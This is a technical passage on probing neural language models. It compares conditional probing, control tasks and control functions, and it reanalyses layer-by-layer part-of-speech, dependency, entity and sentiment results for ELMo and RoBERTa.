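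A probe could allow for interactions by including the product of every number in B with every number in φ(X). For RoBERTa-base and 17 tags, that would add 768 × 768 × 17 = 10,027,008 weights to a probe that otherwise has 26,129 parameters. Hewitt chose linear probes partly because they cannot learn non-linear combinations of features. A score of zero therefore means that adding φ(X) to B does not help a linear probe predict the property, but the two may still determine it together in a way that a linear probe cannot learn.

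The same caution applies to a test in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, which counts two representations as functionally similar for a property if neither adds V-information about it to the other. The two bits in the XOR example pass this test with linear probes but fail it with small neural networks, since each then adds 1 bit to the other.

### Properties that are numbers

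For numerical properties and a probe whose output is a normal distribution of fixed variance, Garg showed that the conditional score divided by Var(Y) is a gain in R²:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) / Var(Y) = R²(B, φ(X)) − R²(B).

Xu and colleagues had proved the version without a baseline. Their result also covers properties made up of several numbers, such as map coordinates, for which the sum of the variances replaces Var(Y).

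The same guarantees hold for R² with ideal probes: adding an input never lowers it, and the gains from adding inputs one at a time sum to the R² of the probe on all of them, though each input's share depends on the order. Combinations of inputs cause the same difficulty as before. In the noisy sum, φ(X) alone explains half the variance of Y and B alone explains none, but together they explain all of it. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) notes that attempts to divide up explained variance face conceptual problems similar to those for Shannon information, and proposes a decomposition that works for any suitable loss function.

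The equivalence depends on the fixed variance. If training could also choose the variance, the lowest log loss would be ½ log₂(2πe × MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the best probe. The conditional score would then be ½ log₂ of the ratio of the baseline's MSE to the MSE with the representation added. A rise in R² from 0.10 to 0.15 would add 0.04 bits, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 would add 0.5 bits because it halves the remaining error. With the fixed variance, both count as a gain of 0.05.

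### What accuracy leaves out

For labels, researchers often report the gain in accuracy, as Garg does for the squares of the Othello board. This gain does not estimate V-information, and it can be zero even when the layer adds something. Suppose a word is a noun 80% of the time, and a layer distinguishes two equally common kinds of context, one where the word is always a noun and one where it is a noun 60% of the time. The best guess is "noun" in both, so accuracy stays at 80%, but the layer has added 0.24 bits.

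Accuracy does have the advantage of a fixed range. Jiang and colleagues point out that scores based on accuracy lie between −1 and 1, whereas measured scores based on log loss have no limits. If the probe assigns a probability of one in a million to a token's true tag, that token adds about 20 bits to the total loss, as much as 200 tokens at 0.1 bits each.

Non-negativity is also less secure for accuracy. It would hold if training picked the most accurate function in V, but training minimises log loss, and the function with the lowest log loss need not be the most accurate. In Hewitt and colleagues' sentiment results for RoBERTa, adding layer zero to a probe on layer seven lowered the log loss from 0.462 to 0.451 bits, but accuracy fell from 87.7% to 86.9%. Layer seven adds the most to layer zero by log loss (0.188 bits, against 0.165 for layer five), while layer five adds the most by accuracy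 (6.7 points, against 6.1 for layer seven). Differences this small may be noise, but the ranking of layers this close can depend on the choice of measure.

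## Control tasks as another way to discount word identity

Conditional probing discounts word identity by giving it to both probes and measuring what the representation adds. Two years earlier, Hewitt and Liang had addressed the same problem with control tasks, which keep the words and their vectors but replace the real tags with random ones, fixed for each word type. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising words, so its accuracy on them indicates how well it could have done on the real task by memorising.

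### Building a control task

The control task for part-of-speech tagging assigns each word type a random tag and gives that tag to every occurrence of the word, regardless of context. If "record" is assigned the adverb tag, both occurrences in "the band will record a new record" are labeled as adverbs. Hewitt and Liang used the 45 Penn Treebank tags and drew each in proportion to its frequency in the corpus, so the control task has about the same mix of labels as the real one.

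The researcher then trains a new probe from the same family on the same vectors, with the control tags as labels, and scores it on held-out text. Subtracting gives the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The network cannot have learned the tags during its own training because they are random. Each word keeps its tag, however, so what the probe memorises still applies to held-out text. Hewitt and Liang contrast this with an older test in which every example gets its own random label. A large enough network can fit those labels in training but cannot predict them for new examples. On a control task, the probe has to recognise the word from its vector and recall the word's tag. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore the share of held-out tokens whose word also occurs in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

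The recipe extends to other tasks with one label per word. In dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent. The parent of "band" in the example is the verb "record". The label is a position, and the number of possible positions varies with sentence length, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules. Every occurrence of the word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

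### How much linear and neural-network probes memorise

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo's first contextual layer, training on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank. The table gives accuracy in per cent for probes with their default settings and for two that they restricted to ten dimensions.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
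| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the linear probe and the neural network differ in accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the control tags. A researcher who looked only at real accuracy would consider them equivalent or slightly prefer the neural network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the neural network's extra 0.1 points may come from its greater capacity rather than from anything in ELMo.

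Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right, probably in part because ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions. A linear classifier can assign arbitrary labels to roughly as many separate points as the vectors have dimensions. About a thousand common words make up most of running text, so memorising their tags is enough to label much of it correctly.

Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the usual way to restrain a neural probe at the time, but it lowered the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping the training early had little effect on tagging. Hewitt and Liang had more success with fewer training sentences, a suitable penalty on large weights, and above all smaller hidden layers. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 12.2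 points on the control tags.

For dependency edges, the choice of probe is less clear. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task. A neural probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. It memorised more but was 3.3 points better at finding parents, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax. In such cases, one might still use a neural probe and tune it for selectivity.

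They also compared the errors of ten linear and ten neural tagging probes. The neural probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.". The linear probes made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that a neural probe can detect separately that a word is a proper noun and that it looks plural, then combine the two. The resulting tag would reflect the probe's computation rather than a distinction that ELMo makes.

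### Side by side with conditional probing

Both methods train two probes and subtract one score from the other, but they vary different things.

| | Control task | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| Main probe | Predicts real tags from φ(X) | Predicts real tags from [B; φ(X)] |
| Comparison probe | Predicts random tags from φ(X) | Predicts real tags from [B; 0] |
| What differs between the probes | The labels | The inputs |
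| What the comparison tests | The probe's capacity to memorise words from φ(X) | The layer's contribution beyond B |
| Usual unit | Accuracy points | Bits |
| What the researcher needs | Labels attached to something that recurs, such as word types | A baseline vector for every example |

Selectivity compares accuracy on two tasks with different labels, so a selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that the context ELMo encodes explains 26% of the tags. In conditional probing, both probes predict the same tags for the same tokens, so the difference is the improvement from φ(X) on that task. The difference in units matters less, since one can compute selectivity from log loss or a conditional score from accuracy.

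A control task has the advantage that the researcher need not choose a baseline, because word identity is built into the labels. Conditional probing can discount anything the researcher can write as a vector, and it also works for whole sentences, as in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments on sentiment. The choice of the baseline B therefore helps define the question being asked. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how language models represent what lies ahead, makes a similar point about baselines that reconstruct a property from the input. A deterministic network's internal states cannot hold information that the complete input lacks, so such baselines help define what the researcher is measuring.

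A third kind of comparison replaces the network with an untrained one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the 2019 paper, distinguishes this from a control task. The untrained network provides a reference accuracy from before training, but it does not directly show how many decisions the probe can make by itself.

### A selective probe can still rely on word identity

High selectivity does not show that a probe uses more than the word's identity, because real tags are much easier to learn from word identity than random ones are. In most trained word vectors, nouns lie near other nouns and verbs near other verbs, so a linear probe can separate the two classes without memorising each word. The control task assigns each word a random tag, so "walk" and "run" may get unrelated tags, and the probe has to learn them one by one. A gap between real and control accuracy is therefore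 likely even for context-free vectors such as GloVe, from which Liu and colleagues' linear probe could predict most tags.

We can make this exact with the small corpus from the worked example, which is 45% always-nouns, 45% always-verbs and 10% a single ambiguous word. Suppose the nouns and verbs each consist of several hundred equally common words, and a coin flip gives each word type the control label "noun" or "verb". The table shows roughly what a linear probe achieves on four possible layers. The conditional score uses the word type as the baseline.

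| What the layer stores | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word's usual tag, or 0 for the ambiguous word | 95% | 55% | 40 points | 0 bits |
| The tag of every token | 100% | 55% | 45 points | 0.1 bits |
| The word type | 95% | 100% | −5 points | 0 bits |
| The word type and the ambiguous word's tag | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0.1 bits |

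The layer in the first row stores nothing that the word type doesn't already determine, yet its selectivity is 40 points. Its control accuracy is low because it stores the same number for all the nouns, and about half of them have the control label "noun". On the control task, the probe therefore gets about half of the unambiguous tokens right, plus all occurrences of the ambiguous word. The layer in the last row stores everything that the word type leaves open, but its selectivity is zero because it also makes every word easy to identify. High selectivity shows that the probe would have trouble learning arbitrary tags from a layer, but not that the tags it predicts correctly depend on context.

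A researcher can still combine the two methods by using selectivity to help choose a probe family and then conditional probing to measure what each layer adds for that family. Capacity matters even when both probes have access to the word's identity, because a powerful probe could memorise combinations of neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman suspected theirs did. Training the control task on [B; φ(X)] would be less useful, because if B identifies the word, the probe can learn the control tags from B, whatever φ(X) contains.

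Hewitt and colleagues take no position on the correct probe family. Hewitt and Liang had also pointed out that words are easier to identify in some layers than in others, which complicates comparisons between layers. Hewitt and colleagues present conditioning on word identity as a direct solution to this problem.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a controlled baseline but dispute how Hewitt and Liang construct theirs. A control task gives each word type a fixed label, which removes ambiguity from the language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but here it always has the same tag. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the resulting task may be trivial and look nothing like natural language. The best solution is a lookup table without learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and assigns the most frequent tag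 to new words. If 3% of held-out tokens were new words and that tag were wrong for 87% of them, the table's accuracy would be 1 − 0.03 × 0.87 = 97.4%.

A lookup table does best on a control task, which is hardly a flaw in a test of memorisation. A more serious problem is that each word always has the same control label, so the control task differs from the real one in difficulty as well as in having arbitrary labels. Memorising each word's usual tag gets some of the real tags wrong, whereas the highest possible accuracy on the control task depends only on how many held-out words are new.

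Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when learning words is a large part of knowing a language. They draw the opposite lesson from the errors on words such as "Systems", arguing that complex probes are more accurate overall and so lead researchers to misjudge the representation less often. Memorisation is harmless if the aim is to estimate all the information in a representation. But a probe that learns from the annotated data which tag goes with each word makes it harder to tell how much of the tagging the network has already done.

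### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues proposed to change the representation instead of the labels. A control function c takes the representation φ(X) and returns something less informative. Theirs return a vector that depends only on the word type, either a one-hot vector or the word's fastText vector. In practice, the researcher just looks the word up. The quantity of interest, the gain, is the information lost by applying c:

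gain = I(Y; φ(X)) − I(Y; c(φ(X))) = I(Y; φ(X) | c(φ(X))).

The second equality holds because φ(X) determines c(φ(X)), so knowing both is the same as knowing φ(X). So the gain is a conditional information, like the quantity that conditional probing estimates. But to estimate it, Pimentel and colleagues train one probe on the contextual vectors and another on the word vectors, then subtract the log losses. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this procedure is the same as baselined probing.

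The procedure would make no difference with unlimited probe capacity and data, but it does in practice, because a probe on BERT's vectors may fail to recover information that is easy to read from fastText. The negative gain in Turkish is an example. A probe given both inputs could have used fastText alone.

The tags may also have been a poor test of what context adds. When Pimentel and colleagues tested dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages. The largest gain was 0.55 bits in English, or 12% of the 4.48 bits of uncertainty in the labels. In five languages the gain was below 5%.

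Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two approaches. They begin by splitting a probe's expected log loss into three terms:

log loss = H(Y) − I(Y; φ(X)) + KL.

H(Y) is the entropy of the tags, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss, in bits, that arises because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the true probabilities well. Zhu and Rudzicz take this as support for Hewitt and Liang, who had asked whether a probe's success reflects the representation or the probe's own learning, a distinction Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy.

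KL is never negative, so even the best-trained probe's loss cannot fall below the uncertainty that the representation leaves. A low loss therefore always requires an informative representation. The KL term is the gap between a particular probe's loss and that limit, and it depends on how accessible the information is to the probe. Pimentel and colleagues count this term as estimation error, whereas V-information includes in its definition the smallest KL that any function in V can reach.

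Zhu and Rudzicz then compare selectivity, measured in log loss, with the gain from a control function. They derive nearly identical errors for the two as estimates of information and conclude that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang give each word a fixed label, so a vector that determines the word also determines the label. A linear probe on ELMo predicted 71.2% of these labels correctly. If the labels were independent of the vectors, no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label.

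Without this assumption, an unlimited probe would predict the control tags of familiar words perfectly, with a log loss of zero, and its loss on the real tags would be H(Y|φ(X)). Its selectivity in bits would therefore be −H(Y|φ(X)), which is zero or negative for every representation. Selectivity can be positive only because real probes are limited, which fits Hewitt and Liang's use of it as a measure of a probe's capacity.

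The experimental support for equivalence is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained tagging probes on a multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity in accuracy and by gain in log loss. The rank correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because the correlations between the accuracy and log-loss versions of the same criterion were similar, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are close to zero. The choice between accuracy and log loss seems to affect the ranking of probes at least as much as the choice of control.

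### Control accuracy depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that complicates this description. They put the sentence and the word in question into a prompt and trained a short series of vectors, placed before the prompt, to make GPT-2 output the right tag, while keeping GPT-2's own weights fixed. They compared this prompt-based probe with a neural-network classifier and a linear classifier trained on GPT-2's internal states, using both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. Accuracies are in per cent and selectivity is in points.

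| Probe | Real tags, trained | Control tags, trained | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, random | Control tags, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompt-based probe is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best when the probes are compared on a random network. There it tags only 13.14% of words correctly, barely more than the 12.58% from always choosing the most frequent tag, while the other two reach 38.84% or more. By this measure, it learns the least on its own. The rankings conflict because its control accuracy drops from 74.48% to 7.66% when random weights replace the trained ones. Control accuracy thus depends on the network as well as on the probe.

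This undermines selectivity as a measure of the probe alone, but it fits how a control task works. The probe learns the arbitrary link between word and tag, and the representation has to make the word recognisable. In Li and colleagues' results, a trained GPT-2 does this far better than a random one, especially for a probe that works through the network's own layers. Selectivity should be read as describing a probe family and a representation together, since a change in either can change the score.

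### Control labels beyond word types

Control tasks remain a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists reporting control-task baselines first among its standards for probing studies. It defines a control task broadly, as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This breadth matters because a probe can predict a random label on held-out data only if the label belongs to something that appeared in training.

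The original control task needs one label per word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* applied it to tagging in six languages and found positive selectivity in every layer of seven models, except for Igbo. For sorting news articles by topic, where the label belongs to a whole text, and recognising names, where a label can belong to several words, the study used untrained networks as the comparison. Its tagging selectivity was low in early layers and peaked in deeper ones. Some of that rise could come from words becoming harder to identify, which lowers control accuracy, rather than from better information about tags.

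Other researchers assign random labels according to the feature they suspect the probe is exploiting. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out reasoning steps before they answer. They copied the internal state at one token of the reasoning into a separate run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise, and used a linear probe to predict this label from the state. States early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

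Their "origin control" gives all states at the same position one random label, so position plays the role that word type plays in tagging. Their "within-position control" shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in different questions. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer match the individual states. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, the real probe scored 0.836, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552, giving selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284.

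The within-position control is the more convincing evidence here. Low accuracy on the origin control doesn't rule out that the real probe relies on the smooth decline in success rates, because arbitrary labels are hard to learn even for a probe that uses position, just as arbitrary tags are hard to learn for a probe that uses word identity. The within-position control preserves that decline, and a probe that can use only the decline barely beats chance.

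The same shuffle would work for tagging if tags were exchanged among occurrences of the same word. "Record" would keep its proportion of nouns, but its tags would no longer fit the sentences. Word identity would predict the shuffled tags as well as before, while context would no longer help, so this control is closer to conditional probing than one that gives each word a random tag. The match is only approximate, because the control probe still has to recognise the word from the layer, whereas conditional probing supplies the word directly.

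A control task tests less when its random labels are assigned to inputs that don't recur. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigned a random answer from A to D to each question and reported selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model's output and below 10 at another. If every question occurs only once, no probe can predict the random answers to held-out questions better than chance, so control accuracy should stay near 25%. Selectivity is then little more than accuracy on the real task minus chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs and found this pattern on a task about whether a count is odd or even. Control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, against a baseline of 50%, while the real probes were almost perfect.

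Random labels can still show that a probe's high accuracy is misleading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined vectors that make a language model perform a task when added to its internal states, and tested whether a probe could read the task's answers from those states. When the task was naming an object's colour, a neural probe ranked the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time in one Llama model, compared with 88.2% for control labels. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by learning little more than the set of possible answers. The pattern was similar in all six models, and the study rejected all six results as evidence that the states contain the answer.

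Some researchers argue that their task makes the control unnecessary. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how language models count characters, argues that a probe with access only to a token's identity would have no basis for predicting the count. This argument holds as long as the probe's training data did not include the same words with the same counts.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used both random labels and a simple baseline. It shuffled the training labels to check whether the probe had found a real association between states and labels. It also trained a probe on short character sequences from the input text, without the model's internal states, to measure how well surface text predicts the labels. Measuring what the states add to the text would take one more probe, trained on both.

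## What conditioning changes in layer-by-layer findings

Researchers who train one probe per layer usually credit a property to the layer with the highest score. By 2019, several groups had done this for grammar and found that accuracy peaked in the early or middle layers and declined towards the top. But when Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to parts of speech, they found that the later layers of the one transformer they tested kept nearly everything that context contributes to the tag and lost mostly information about the word itself.

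### The early peak

The pattern goes back to the paper that introduced ELMo, *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), in which a linear classifier tagged 97.3% of words correctly from the first contextual layer and 96.8% from the second. ELMo's layers are LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, so the decline might have been peculiar to that design. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), Peters, Neumann and colleagues compared three designs. Tagging accuracy peaked at the bottom contextual layer of a four-layer LSTM, at the second of six layers in a transformer (the design behind BERT and RoBERTa), and at the third of sixteen layers in a convolutional network. Accuracy at recovering phrase structure peaked at the same layer as tagging or higher, and accuracy at matching a pronoun to its noun peaked near the top. Peters and colleagues concluded that lower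 layers specialise in local syntax, higher ones in longer-range relationships, and the topmost in predicting words.

Liu and colleagues found something similar on a wider range of tasks. Averaged over their target tasks, linear probes scored 64.40 on ELMo's layer zero, 79.05 on layer one and 77.72 on layer two. In transformers, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle. To explain the decline, they retrained a word predictor on each layer of several ELMo variants and found that the layers best at predicting words were the worst for probing. They hypothesized that a fixed-size vector has to trade general information for information specific to the network's own task. This leaves open which general information is lost first, and a single score per layer cannot show whether the layer has lost the effects of context or information about the word itself.

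### Cumulative scoring

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, saw a related problem with single-layer probes. Information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, and the network may discard it higher up. They therefore asked what each layer adds to all the layers below it. For every task they trained a series of probes, P(0), P(1) and so on, where P(ℓ) has access to layers zero to ℓ through a weighted sum of their vectors:

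h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_ℓh_ℓ).

The weights s₀ to s_ℓ are positive and sum to one, γ is an overall scale, and training sets them all along with the probe. The differential score of a layer is the improvement from including it:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(P(ℓ)) − Score(P(ℓ−1)).

The score is F1, which combines how many of the probe's labels are right with how many of the true labels it finds. To place a task at a single depth, they averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements:

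expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums starting at ℓ = 1.

If layers 1 through 4 add 6, 2, 1 and 1 points, the expected layer is (6 + 4 + 3 + 4)/10 = 1.7. This calculation excludes whatever P(0) already predicts correctly from layer zero.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents (phrases), dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Traditional language-processing software runs its stages in much the same order, hence the paper's title. The order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after they identified it as the thing being smoked. The depth at which information seems to appear also depends on the measure. Most of the improvement came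 in layers 1 to 7, but the weights s of a probe with access to the whole network were concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

A differential score is close to a conditional score whose baseline is every layer below, but it is less sensitive because it uses a weighted sum of the layers. A probe on a concatenation has a separate weight matrix for each input, while a probe on the sum applies one matrix to all of them. In the earlier coin-flip example, B is an unrelated flip and φ(X) is the sum of Y and B. A linear probe on the concatenation recovers Y by subtracting B. Positive weights can only add more of B to the mixture, so the cumulative score for φ(X) would be 0.5 bits instead of 1.

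More importantly, cumulative and conditional scoring answer different questions. Suppose layer zero leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the tag, layer one resolves it, layer two copies the result and layer three discards it. For layers one to three, cumulative scoring gives differential scores of 0.1, 0 and 0, while the conditional scores over layer zero are 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Cumulative scoring shows where information first becomes available, but it cannot show that a later layer has lost it, because the probe still has the layers below. Measuring how long information lasts requires probing the later layers without the intermediate ones.

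### A doubt about ELMo's two layers

Hewitt and Liang used their control tasks, which give every word type a fixed random tag, to test whether ELMo's first layer really represents parts of speech better than its second. They also probed an LSTM with random weights that ran on ELMo's trained word vectors. This LSTM can mix information from neighbouring words but has not learned how to. The figures are for linear probes, with accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

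| Representation | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer one | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer two | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer one has the highest accuracy. Layer two is barely better than random weights, and with a neural probe it is slightly worse, at 97.0% against 97.1%. But layer two has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes use a word's identity as a clue to its tag, and that this clue is easier to extract from layer one, which is closer to the word vectors. Layer one's higher accuracy might then come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

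They described layer two's higher selectivity as consistent across all probes, but their results contain an exception. A bilinear probe that predicted each word's grammatical parent did better with layer one on both measures, with 89.7% accuracy and a selectivity of 6.7 points, against 84.5% and 6.2 for layer two. For parts of speech, they left open which layer was better.

### ELMo with layer zero supplied

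Hewitt and colleagues took up that question in 2021. They trained linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa-base to predict five properties of English text, always with layer zero as the baseline B:

- coarse part-of-speech tags (17 categories, abbreviated upos)
- fine-grained English part-of-speech tags (xpos)
- the dependency label (a word's grammatical relation to its parent)
- named entities, such as people and organisations
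- whether a sentence is positive or negative (sentiment).

The sentiment data came from SST-2, a standard set of labelled sentences, and the data for the other tasks came from OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus. For sentiment, the probe received the average of a sentence's word vectors. The table gives ELMo's scores in bits.

| Property | Baselined, layer one | Baselined, layer two | Conditional, layer one | Conditional, layer two |
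|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Subtracting across the rows gives layer one's lead over layer two on each measure. It also shows how much of the baseline's information each layer has lost, which is the conditional score minus the baselined score.

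| Property | Lead, baselined | Lead, conditional | Lost by layer one | Lost by layer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Fine tags | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Dependency labels | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Entities | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

For coarse tags, supplying layer zero halves layer one's lead over layer two. Hewitt and Liang were partly right that the lead came from easier access to the word, but layer one still adds slightly more than layer two. For dependency labels, the lead shrinks by just over a quarter, and for entities and sentiment it changes little or not at all. Because the published scores have only two decimals, each difference can be off by 0.01, so the 0.01 lead for fine tags and the −0.01 for sentiment call for caution.

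Hewitt and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech information beyond what layer zero provides lasts much deeper into ELMo and RoBERTa than researchers had thought. This somewhat overstates the ELMo result, since the model has only two contextual layers and the lead shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. The evidence from RoBERTa is stronger.

### Why selectivity favours layer two

Selectivity puts layer two ahead of layer one by 5.4 points, but the conditional score puts layer one ahead. From layer one to layer two, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random tags, so selectivity rises by 5.4. Layer two scores higher on selectivity only because its representation makes words harder for the probe to memorise.

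Conditional probing does not reward making words hard to identify, because both of its probes receive the word's layer-zero vector. Layer one still adds slightly more to that vector.

Both methods indicate that a linear probe recovers the word less easily from layer two. Control accuracy is lower there, and more information from the baseline is lost (for coarse tags, 0.04 bits against 0.02). Hewitt and Liang were right that this complicates comparing raw accuracies, but higher selectivity doesn't make layer two the better representation of parts of speech.

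### RoBERTa's twelve layers

RoBERTa-base has enough layers to show how scores change with depth. The coarse-tag scores below are calculated from the log losses that Hewitt and colleagues list for every layer. The conditional scores use the probe on two copies of layer zero as their baseline. Its loss differs slightly from that of the probe on one copy, so the last column doesn't always exactly match the difference between the other two.

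| Layer | Baselined score | Conditional score | Lost from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.215 | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.028 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.045 |

The baselined score has the familiar early peak, at layer 4, and drops by a fifth by layer 12. The conditional score stays between 0.224 and 0.227 bits from layer 3 to layer 11 and dips only at the end. The information lost from the baseline never decreases from one layer to the next. A probe on layer 4 alone gets 97.6% of the tags right, and a probe on layer 12 alone gets 96.9%. Adding layer zero raises these to 97.7% and 97.5%.

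For each of the five properties, the next table compares layer 12 with the layer where the baselined score is highest (for entities, layers 5 and 6 tie with layer 4). The last column gives the share of the drop in baselined score between those two layers that comes from lost baseline information.

| Property | Layer | Baselined there | Baselined at 12 | Conditional there | Conditional at 12 | Share from the baseline |
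|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 4 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 | 84% |
| Fine tags | 4 | 0.212 | 0.162 | 0.219 | 0.213 | 88% |
| Dependency labels | 4 | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 | 25% |
| Entities | 4 | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 | 13% |
| Sentiment | 7 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 | 7% |

The fine tags behave like the coarse ones. Nearly all of the apparent decline disappears once the probe has layer zero.

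Conditioning flattens the curve for dependency labels, but three quarters of the decline remains, so RoBERTa's last layers do contain less linearly usable information about grammatical relations beyond what layer 0 provides. The information lost from the baseline is also U-shaped here, falling from 0.064 bits at layer 1 to 0.026 at layer 3 and returning to 0.064 by layer 12. A plausible explanation for the loss at layer 1 is that the layer mixes the word's own vector with information from its neighbours, and that a linear probe separates the two more easily when it also has the word's vector on its own. This seems more likely than the first contextual layer having discarded information about the word.

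For entities, the two curves nearly coincide, rising until about layer 4, staying fairly level for several layers and declining a little at the end. Sentiment has the most pronounced peak. Layer 1 adds only 0.006 bits to layer 0, layer 7 adds 0.188 and layer 12 adds 0.076. Layer 0 holds some information about sentiment, since single words like "dreadful" reveal a good deal, but RoBERTa's later layers lose little of it. The decline after layer 7 is almost entirely a loss of information that came from context.

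Conditioning barely affects the early part of the curves, because layers close to layer zero have lost little of its information. Layer 2 reaches 97% of the highest conditional score for coarse tags, 94% for dependency labels, 91% for entities and 13% for sentiment. The baselined figures are 99%, 94%, 91% and 7%. Properties therefore become available in much the same order with either score, from grammar to meaning, and this order loosely resembles the one Tenney and colleagues found in BERT.

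When scores barely change across layers, the highest-scoring layer is a poor summary of the results. The conditional score for coarse tags is highest at layer 8, but the score at layer 4 is only 0.001 bits lower. Probes on one and two copies of layer zero, which contain identical information, also differ by 0.001 bits for coarse tags, and by 0.004 for sentiment, so differences this small are not evidence about the network. The highest conditional score for dependency labels is at layer 4, but this comparison doesn't show that grammatical relations come before parts of speech.

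### Repeats on other models

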